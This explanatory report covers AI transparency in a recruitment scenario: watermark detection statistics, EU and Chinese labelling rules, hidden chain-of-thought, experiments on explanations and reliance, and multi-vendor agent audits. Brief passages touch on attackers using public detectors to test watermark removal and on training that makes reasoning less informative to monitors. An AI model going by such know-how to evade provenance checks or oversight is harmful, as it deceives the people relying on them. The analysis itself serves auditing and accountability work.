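Plain text has nowhere to attach a record, so the watermark has to be in the choice of words. In a well-known design, the program running the model uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each new token. The division looks random to anyone without the key. The program adds a small number to the score of every token in one half, then samples as usual. Over a long text, tokens from the favoured half appear noticeably more often than they would by chance.

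Favouring some words over others can change the content of the output as well as its style. In the payroll example, "reject" normally has a probability of 0.67. If the program favours only "hold" and adds 1 to its score, the probability of "reject" falls to 0.47. If it favours only "reject", that probability rises to 0.84. The token before the recommendation is always the same, so the key would favour the same words for all 400 applicants.

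Some newer watermarks leave each token's probability unchanged when averaged over many keys, but a single key can still favour one outcome after a fixed phrase. The safest solution is to leave the recommendation unmarked, which the guidelines permit for single words.

The watermark is weak where one token is much more likely than any other. If a token has a probability of 0.99 and the watermark favours the only alternative, adding 1 to the alternative's score lowers the first token's probability only to 0.97. A payroll table or a quotation therefore carries much less of the signal than a freely worded description of a candidate.

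#### The detection test

The detector needs the key but not the model. It divides the vocabulary again at each position in the text and counts the favoured tokens. In unmarked text, about half the tokens should be favoured by chance. For *g* favoured tokens out of *n*, the test score is

$$z=\frac{g-n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

The numerator is the number of favoured tokens minus the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance difference.

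| Text | Favoured tokens | Expected by chance | z | Unmarked texts that would score as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 130 (65%) | 100 | 30/7.07 = 4.2 | About 1 in 75,000 |
| 40 tokens | 26 (65%) | 20 | 6/3.16 = 1.9 | About 1 in 25 |

Both texts have the same share of favoured tokens, but only the longer one is strong evidence of a watermark. If the employer tested a 40-token paragraph from each of 400 cover letters and treated 26 or more favoured tokens as proof, it would flag about 16 applicants even if people had written every letter. This is why the Code exempts very short texts.

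Mixing marked text with other text also weakens the signal. Suppose someone quotes the 200-token text in an 800-token report and writes the other 600 tokens themselves. The report would contain about 130 + 300 = 430 favoured tokens, which gives a *z* of only 2.1. Testing each passage separately would make the quotation easier to detect, but each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm.

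The formula assumes that each token is separate evidence. If a form letter repeats the same phrase twenty times, a detector using the formula would count one coincidence twenty times. Counting each distinct pair of neighbouring tokens only once prevents this.

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who introduced this kind of watermark in 2023, set the threshold at 4 and found no false positives in about 500 human-written passages of around 200 tokens. This result agrees with the theory, but the sample is too small to confirm a false-positive rate as low as one in tens of thousands. Even if the true rate were 1 in 200, a test of 500 passages would find no false positives about 8% of the time.

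### Images, fingerprints and logs

A picture can hold a watermark more easily than a paragraph because far more of its data can change without anyone noticing. One method adds the watermark to the finished picture. Developers train one network to hide a string of bits in slight changes across the picture, and another to read the bits back. During training, they distort the pictures before the second network reads them, so that the networks learn a watermark that survives compression or cropping.

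Another method puts the watermark in the random noise that the generator starts from. The detector runs the denoising process approximately in reverse and checks the recovered noise for the watermark.

The detection test resembles the one for text. Suppose a watermark has 48 bits and the detector reads 40 of them correctly from a compressed copy. An unmarked picture would match at least 40 bits by chance about once in 600,000 tries. The watermark can lose several bits and still be detected, whereas changing a single bit of the picture data breaks the match with a C2PA hash.

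Providers can also keep records of what their systems generate. A log stores text word for word, so that the provider can check whether a passage came from its model. A fingerprint reduces a picture or recording to a short description that stays similar when the original is slightly altered. The Code treats both as optional additions that can't replace the required layers. Providers that use either must let users control what is stored and for how long.

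These logs contain only outputs, and the Code states that it creates no general commitment to keep prompts. A log made for detection could confirm that the recruiting software wrote the payroll applicant's assessment, but the software maker would also need the prompt and settings to rerun the screening.

Forensic detectors check unmarked content for signs that AI generated it. The Code makes them optional because the technology is too immature to meet the legal requirements. In a 2023 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Those detectors are now old, but an employer would need strong evidence of improvement before using a current one on job applicants' writing.

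### Detectors that anyone can use

A company can publish the key for checking C2PA metadata more safely than the key for checking the text watermark above. C2PA uses one key to sign a record and another to verify it, so anyone can check a record without being able to forge one. The text watermark uses the same secret key for marking and detection, so anyone who had the key could detect the mark but could also put it on text that the model never wrote.

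A public detector lets attackers check whether they have defeated the watermark, even if the key is kept secret. A company can make this harder by limiting the number of queries or admitting only approved users. But then a journalist who wants to check a picture has to send it to the company that may have made it, trust the answer, and rely on the service staying online.

The official texts are meant to address both concerns. The guidelines favour public standards that anyone can implement, ideally on their own device, and allow private detectors only until such standards exist. The Code requires detection to be free, but providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use. Regulators, media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups always get free access with no volume limit.

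For plain text, providers may restrict the watermark detector to verified experts, because its results are less reliable than for other content. The payroll applicant might not qualify. If a company shuts down its detector without replacing it, it must give the detector to the authorities. They then keep access, but the public loses it.

#### Finding the right detector

One company's detector cannot recognise text marked with another company's key. The IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, points out that someone checking for a watermark currently has to try each system in turn. This is slow and increases false alarms. If 40 detectors each wrongly flag one unmarked picture in 1,000 and their errors are independent, about 3.9% of unmarked pictures will trigger at least one of them.

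The Code requires signatories to introduce a solution by 2 February 2027. They can choose one of these approaches, or another that works comparably well:

- A common interface that sends each query to the relevant detectors and returns the results in a form that any program can interpret.
- A public "signpost" in the content that identifies the detector to use.
- A shared detector run by a group of providers that any other signatory can join.

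The signpost seems the best way to reduce false alarms, because it usually leaves only one detector to run. It also lets the main watermark stay secret. But a signpost that everyone can read is probably easier to damage or fake than the watermark it points to, and if a picture loses its signpost, every detector would again have to be tried. If companies choose different approaches, they could all meet the deadline and still not be fully compatible.

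Nobody can yet compare how well different providers' methods work. The Code requires providers to test their marks against compression, cropping, screenshots and deliberate attacks, but it sets no maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers may use their own. One provider could report 99% detection on lightly compressed pictures and another 90% on heavily cropped ones, and a buyer could not tell from these figures which watermark was better.

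### Visible labels in the EU and China

Under Article 50(5), people must receive the information about a mark no later than their first exposure to the content. In the guidelines, first exposure means the moment when someone opens the detector to check the content. Providers therefore don't have to put anything visible on a picture, and a viewer who doesn't suspect that it was generated may never find out.

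Deployers must add visible labels to only two kinds of content. The first is deepfakes, meaning images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The second is generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Neither duty has a grace period.

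The employer's letter to the payroll applicant needs no label because it isn't published text, but a generated video of the company's chief executive inviting people to apply would need one. The Code offers a free icon with the letters "AI", which could go in the top right corner of the video. In user tests, people understood the icon significantly better when it included a word such as "modified", but the Code makes the word optional.

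China has required labels since 1 September 2025, under the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content. Labelling rules differ mainly in who has to act.

| Question | EU, under Article 50 and the Code | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds a visible label? | Deployers, for deepfakes and some published text | Service providers, for output that could mislead the public, such as chatbot text, synthetic voices and realistic faces |
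| Which hidden marks are required? | Signed metadata and a watermark for most content | Metadata identifying the provider and the content; watermarks are encouraged |
| What must platforms do? | The Code encourages them to preserve metadata | Check uploaded files for metadata and label generated content |

Chinese platforms label content as generated if they find the metadata, as possibly generated if only the uploader says so, and as suspected if they only detect signs of generation. Users can ask a provider for content without a visible label, but the provider must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months.

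China's rules deal more directly with the weakness that The Washington Post's test found, because they require platforms to check for metadata and tell viewers what they find. But they rely more heavily on metadata, which is the easier layer to lose, and the "suspected" label depends on the kind of forensic detection that the Code describes as immature. The metadata must also follow a Chinese standard, so a company that sells an image generator in both markets may have to write two records into each file, one for Chinese platforms and one for C2PA software.

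### What a mark would tell the applicant

Suppose the payroll applicant receives a copy of her assessment as a PDF in 2027, after the grace period has ended, and checks it with a free detector. The result could show that the recruiting software generated the text on a certain date and that nobody has altered it since. She could download a signed copy of this result and use it if the employer claimed that a recruiter had written the assessment.

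A mark shows who or what made a piece of content, but not why the model produced those words, so she could not learn from it whether the employment gap counted against her. An assessment that gives a false reason for a rejection can still carry a valid signature.

The metadata could still help an investigator look for the real reason. The Code encourages providers to record the system's name, the company and the time, and allows them to add the model's identifier and version. If the software maker included the version, the investigator would know which model to use when rerunning her CV with the gap closed.

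## Choosing when the goals conflict

When regulators or customers ask for more disclosure, better explanations and compatible formats, a company may object that it can't deliver all three. If spending more would let it do so, the obstacle is cost. If no amount of money would, because giving one person more of one thing leaves someone else with less of another, the company faces a real trade-off. In other cases, the goals only seem to conflict because of the terms used to describe them.

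### Telling a cost from a trade-off

Transparency and explainability seem to conflict mostly because people confuse the terms. A developer that publishes its model's weights has disclosed a great deal, but the payroll applicant can't find the reason for her rejection in billions of numbers. A 200-page system card doesn't help her either, because it describes the model in general. Researchers can use published weights to develop an explanation, but that takes further work. Wan and colleagues found that publishing weights doesn't guarantee other disclosures.

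Explaining every rejection can cost far more than the screening itself. Suppose one screening run costs one euro cent. Testing ten facts in a CV with 50 runs each, plus 50 runs of the original, takes 550 runs and costs €5.50. For 250 rejected applicants that comes to €1,375, compared with €4 to screen all 400. An employer that runs the tests only for people who ask will spend far less. Storing the prompts costs almost nothing, since 400 prompts of 1,500 tokens take up about 2.4 megabytes, so expense is not a good reason to delete them.

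When a shared documentation form omits details that one country requires, the conflict is also a matter of cost, because a company can keep a complete record and produce a separate document for each law. Text watermarks involve a real trade-off between an open and a secret detector, at least where the key that detects the watermark can also be used to forge it, because publishing the key so that anyone can check a text also lets anyone fake the mark.

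### Why developers withhold reasoning text

A reasoning model's chain of thought often mentions influences that its final reply leaves out, so an investigator would like to read it, but most customers can't. Anthropic tells developers that they never see Claude's raw chain of thought. They can get a summary, though Anthropic omits it by default on many models, and the customer pays the same either way. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written when o3 and o4-mini were current, describes a similar policy, which it says is "for safety". Users can read the raw text from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, but according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, they can't read it from the models OpenAI hosts.

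The developers' main argument concerns distillation, training one model on another's output. A chain of thought is especially useful for this because it contains worked steps as well as answers. Anthropic writes that rivals often distil models on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts. It adds that the copies can acquire a model's capabilities without its safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks. The argument is both commercial and about safety, and outsiders can't easily tell how much weight each concern carries.

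When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it also cited user experience and monitoring as grounds for hiding the model's reasoning from users. A company that shows the reasoning to customers has an incentive to train the model to make it look presentable, and that training can make the reasoning less informative.

Critics reply that this secrecy harms users. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) accepts that full reasoning text makes copying easier, but argues that summaries leave out steps people need in order to understand and check an answer. It proposes rewording the text so that people keep the information while a model trained on it learns less. In one test, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 46.88 on a mathematics competition after training on the reworded text, compared with 54.17 after training on the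 original. That would slow a competitor but not stop it. Hiding the text may not stop copying either, because *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, 2026) found that answers and summaries can still be used for it.

The developers' case is strongest against showing every customer every chain of thought, and much weaker against releasing a single one. Someone copying a model needs a large number of examples, while the payroll applicant's dispute concerns one text of perhaps a few thousand tokens. A provider could store the reasoning for decisions about people and release it to an authority or a court in a disputed case. This would mostly remove the trade-off for the investigator, though not for the public. The text would still be incomplete evidence, and rerunning the model with an edited CV doesn't require it.

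### Whether explanations improve people's judgement

The usual argument for showing explanations is that they help people decide when to trust a model. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight hard two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from Theta, a fictional AI system that was right half the time. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer came with a paragraph of supporting details, three links to sources, both or neither.

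| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the results for right and wrong answers. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study had answered incorrectly.

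Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that reduction. When Theta was right and gave no sources, an explanation also cut the share of people who would have asked a follow-up question from 71.4% to 28.2%.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Some of that difference may come from more careful people opening more links. Explanations did help in one situation, when they contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it didn't. A model that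 writes more consistently would remove that warning sign without necessarily being right more often.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation, using five groups of 25 high school graduates. Each participant saw eight difficult science and mathematics problems with AI answers, half of which were wrong, and earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

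| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues claim more than their figures support. They conclude that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only the two-sided arguments help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the full reasoning accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw nothing, and those who saw the summary did slightly better on both measures. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so a difference between two groups has a standard error of around seven points. Two-sided arguments appeared to reduce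 acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points, which could easily be chance. The idea takes little effort to try, so it deserves a larger trial.

In 83.0% of cases, participants rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning text. But a different model had written that argument afterwards, so it could not be a record of how the first model reached its answer. An employer that asks applicants or recruiters which explanation they prefer may therefore choose the less faithful one.

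Other experiments also suggest that people should see the underlying evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, with two evidence documents one click away on the same screen. Participants most often named the evidence as the most useful information, but they used it less when they also had a written explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but they did not help people reject wrong advice. Participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

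In recruiting, misplaced reliance on a model can turn its bias into the employer's decision. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which people advised by a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI advice chose equally across groups. A recruiter who reads a fluent paragraph about the payroll applicant may never look at her dates of employment. The software could first show the relevant lines of her CV, then show the model's assessment only after the recruiter has recorded a view.

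None of these experiments tested explanations that researchers had verified as faithful, and participants were judging whether an answer was right, not contesting a decision about themselves. The results justify caution about showing recruiters persuasive text, but they are weak grounds for refusing the applicant a tested statement of what caused her rejection.

### What common interfaces leave out

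Software from different companies usually communicates through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests and replies. Language model APIs are easy to swap because they all accept and return text, but attribution often needs more than the input and output text.

Some APIs also return the logarithms of token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found these for all available xAI models, several OpenAI models and many open-weight ones, but *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports that several APIs rejected the request or returned nothing usable. Providers that supply probabilities typically do so only for the 20 most likely tokens. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) found that this limit had almost no effect on accuracy in tests on yes-or-no verdicts. It would probably matter little for the payroll software too,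 because all three of its permitted recommendations would probably be among the top 20.

The limit matters more for longer text. To find out whether the employment gap caused a particular sentence in the assessment, an analyst would want the probability of that exact sentence with and without the gap. Closed APIs generally score only the text the model generates, not text the analyst supplies. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) had to run one attribution method locally because the method needed the model's scores for the whole vocabulary.

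If an interface doesn't return probabilities, the software maker can often estimate them from repeated runs, at extra cost. Missing activations are harder to replace, because rerunning the model doesn't reveal them. But an interface could provide more evidence without exposing the weights. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) notes that an auditor can work with a model's raw scores without seeing its parameters.

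Even someone who sees all the probabilities can't always tell what caused them. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) argues that an outsider who sees only a system's outputs can't generally tell whether a preference comes from the model or from an adjustment that the company makes while running it. In the payroll example, the scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "reject", "hold" and "invite" might come straight from the model. Or the model might give 1, 1 and 0, and the company's software might add 1 to "reject". Both produce the same probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

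An auditor with an unadjusted copy of the model could detect the adjustment, because that copy would give "reject" a probability of only 0.42. The paper is conceptual and offers no evidence that large providers make hidden adjustments of this kind. Its argument is still a reason for regulators to ask for a reference copy of the model as well as access to the product.

### An agent that uses three vendors

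An agent is a system in which a language model chooses a series of actions and uses other software to carry them out. Suppose the recruiting software maker rebuilds its product as an agent with parts from three vendors. The first vendor's service summarises each CV, and the second's gives the CV a suitability score from 0 to 100. The third vendor's language model reads the summary, the score and the job advertisement, then writes the assessment.

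For the payroll applicant, the summary includes the line "14-month gap", and the scoring service returns 41 without a reason. The language model writes "reject", and a recruiter clicks "approve". The three services work together smoothly, but each passes on only text or a number. If the scoring service lowered her score because of the gap, its output doesn't record that.

With the stored messages, the software maker can find part of the cause by rerunning the language model with the same inputs, then changing one at a time. Deleting the line about the gap lowers the probability of "reject" from 0.67 to 0.60. An investigator who stopped there would conclude that the gap hardly mattered.

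The software maker then asks the scoring vendor to rescore the CV with the gap closed, and the score rises from 41 to 63. Putting 63 into the original prompt lowers the probability of "reject" to 0.38, and making both changes lowers it to 0.30. Most of the gap's effect therefore came through the score. If the vendor has retired that version of its service or refuses to run it again, the software maker can show that the score mattered but not that the gap reduced it.

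A thorough investigation needs both partial replays and complete reruns. Replaying the agent with the recorded tool results held fixed isolates one step. Rerunning the whole agent many times measures the edit's overall effect, including any change in which tools the language model uses or their order. Many reruns are needed because the model might skip the scoring service or reorder the tools for reasons unrelated to the edit.

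Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, expect agents' compliance with explanation rules to depend more on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on presenting a chain of thought. That fits this case, because the language model had no information about how the scoring service arrived at 41 and could not have reported it. They also call a standard format for agents' action logs an open priority. Without one, the software maker may receive three logs that use different identifiers for the same applicant and show events in conflicting orders because their clocks are not synchronized.

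Approval logs are useful too. If the log shows that the recruiter approved 250 rejections in ten minutes, an average of 2.4 seconds each, the employer can hardly claim that a person considered them. But a log can't show why a vendor's model produced a score.

The law helps only partly. Syed and colleagues point out that the AI Act has no separate legal category for agents, so this agent is high-risk because it is used in recruitment. From December 2027, the Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically and employers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. But a dispute can last years, as the Vienna credit case did. The software maker would have to secure longer storage and the right to reruns in its contracts.

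### Limits from confidentiality, privacy and security

Some information can't be shared with everyone who would find it useful. Standing instructions may contain trade secrets. A comparison with other candidates could reveal their personal data. A detailed account of how a company screens out malicious documents could help someone evade the screening, and publishing the exact phrases that earn a high score would let applicants score well by copying them.

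These reasons justify controlling who sees the information much more often than they justify withholding it from everyone. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes clean rooms (isolated environments where auditors can analyse sensitive material) and clean teams (whose members see confidential information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions). A regulator could test the standing instructions this way and give the applicant only the result that concerns her.

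Privacy also conflicts with keeping records, even when access is restricted. Keeping all 400 CVs and prompts for years would help an applicant who complains late, but it would also leave all 400 applicants at risk of a data breach for longer, including many who will never complain. The employer has to choose how long to keep the files, and the period in which applicants can still bring a claim is reasonable if the employer restricts access to the files and then deletes them.

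### The case for a simpler model

A company could avoid many of these difficulties by using a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard. The best-known argument for this is Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that a simplified explanation of a complex model must be wrong for some inputs, because an explanation that matched the model on every input could replace the model.

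She also argues that simplicity does not usually reduce accuracy much when the data consists of meaningful columns. In her main example, three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula is secret.

An invented scorecard for the payroll job shows the attraction. It gives 10 points for each year of payroll experience (up to five years), 15 for each of the two payroll systems in the advertisement, and 20 for a payroll qualification. Anyone with at least 70 points gets an invitation. The applicant has six years of experience, knows one system and has no qualification, so she scores 50 + 15 = 65. The employer could truthfully write that she would have been invited if she had known the second system, whereas the same letter was misleading about the language model.

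CVs are mostly free text, so a person or a model must first turn them into structured facts. If a language model does this by rating each candidate's experience, its ratings could include a hidden penalty for an employment gap. The risk is smaller if the model extracts only facts that people can check, such as dates and the names of payroll systems, and quotes the line of the CV that supports each one. An applicant can also correct a wrong date far more easily than a low rating.

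A scorecard also ignores whatever its designers left out. If the extraction looked only for job titles, someone who ran payroll for years as an "office manager" would get no points for that experience. A readable rule can still be unfair. A scorecard that counted only continuous employment would penalise the applicant for her gap, although she and a regulator could see the rule and challenge it.

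Being able to read a model doesn't necessarily help people catch its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) describes experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

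Evidence on accuracy in recruitment is limited. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares general language models with Match Score, a model built for hiring, and argues that employers can hire fairly without sacrificing technical merit. The researchers compared their own company's product with competitors, so independent replication would be valuable. A model built for hiring isn't necessarily readable, so the comparison provides little evidence about scorecards.

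Human recruiters may be no more transparent than a language model. A recruiter who skims 400 CVs also applies weights that nobody has written down, and can't be rerun fifty times on the same CV as a model can. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) estimates the weight a model gives to each characteristic by having it rate invented candidate profiles, and proposes the same experiment for human recruiters.

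Rudin's argument seems right for jobs with requirements as definite as the payroll post's. The employer should have to show that a language model selects better candidates than a scorecard before accepting a system that is harder to explain. The argument is weaker for jobs that depend on a portfolio or an unusual career, because reducing an application to a few columns would discard most of what matters. Language models built to be readable aren't yet a practical alternative, because they cost far more to run and exist only at small sizes.

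### A procedure for deciding

An employer should decide what it owes people before it chooses the technology. Otherwise it will be tempted to define the minimum as whatever its software can already produce. The steps below follow that order.

1. Write down the minimum for each addressee. The applicant needs the reason for her result, evidence that changing it changes the outcome, and a way to correct mistakes. The recruiter needs the lines of the CV behind each claim. The regulator needs to be able to repeat the screening.
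2. Assign access in tiers. The public gets the system's purpose, known limitations and error rates for different groups. The employer, as deployer, also gets the logs and test results for its own applicants. The regulator can see confidential instructions and run its own tests, in a clean room if necessary. The applicant gets her own data and explanation, whatever the public tier contains.
3. Require every supplier to preserve evidence. Contracts should cover the exact inputs and outputs, a version identifier, any available probabilities, and a period during which the supplier will rerun altered inputs on the same version.
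4. Try it before launch. Take twenty test rejections and see whether the companies can produce the minimum for each within a month, the normal time limit for an answer under the GDPR.
5. If they can't, change the design. If no affordable design meets the minimum, don't use the system for this decision.

The tiers depend on what each group can do with the information. Orgad and colleagues note that developers can use details of a model's mechanism, while policymakers rely on summaries of the whole system's fairness or compliance. Giving everyone the regulator's file would expose secrets and other applicants' data, and most readers still wouldn't find an answer in it.

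In the payroll case, the employer could compare three designs:

| Question | One hosted language model | Agent with three vendors | Fact extraction and a scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the applicant get a tested reason? | Yes, with about 100 reruns to test one fact, costing €1 | Only if the scoring vendor reruns the same version | Yes, from the points, after checking the extracted facts |
| What does the recruiter see? | A written assessment, with CV lines if the software maker adds them | An assessment and an unexplained score | Points, each with the supporting line of the CV |
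| What can the regulator repeat? | The whole screening, if the companies kept the prompt, settings and version | The final step, and the rest only if the other vendors cooperate | The extraction by software and the scoring by hand |
| What is the main weakness? | Results vary with chance and wording | The decisive cause may be inside a service nobody can test | It misses relevant experience that the scorecard doesn't list |
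| Does it meet the minimum? | Yes, if the contracts guarantee logs and reruns | No, until the scoring vendor accepts the same terms | Yes, if applicants can correct the extracted facts |

The scorecard is the best choice for this job. The hosted model could be acceptable for a job with less definite requirements, but the employer would still have to remove its penalty for employment gaps, because meeting the minimum for explanation would not make the penalty lawful or fair. The agent should not screen anyone until its scoring vendor agrees to preserve versions and rerun altered CVs.

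If no supplier will accept such terms, the employer can still have people read the CVs. Reading 400 at three minutes each takes 20 hours.
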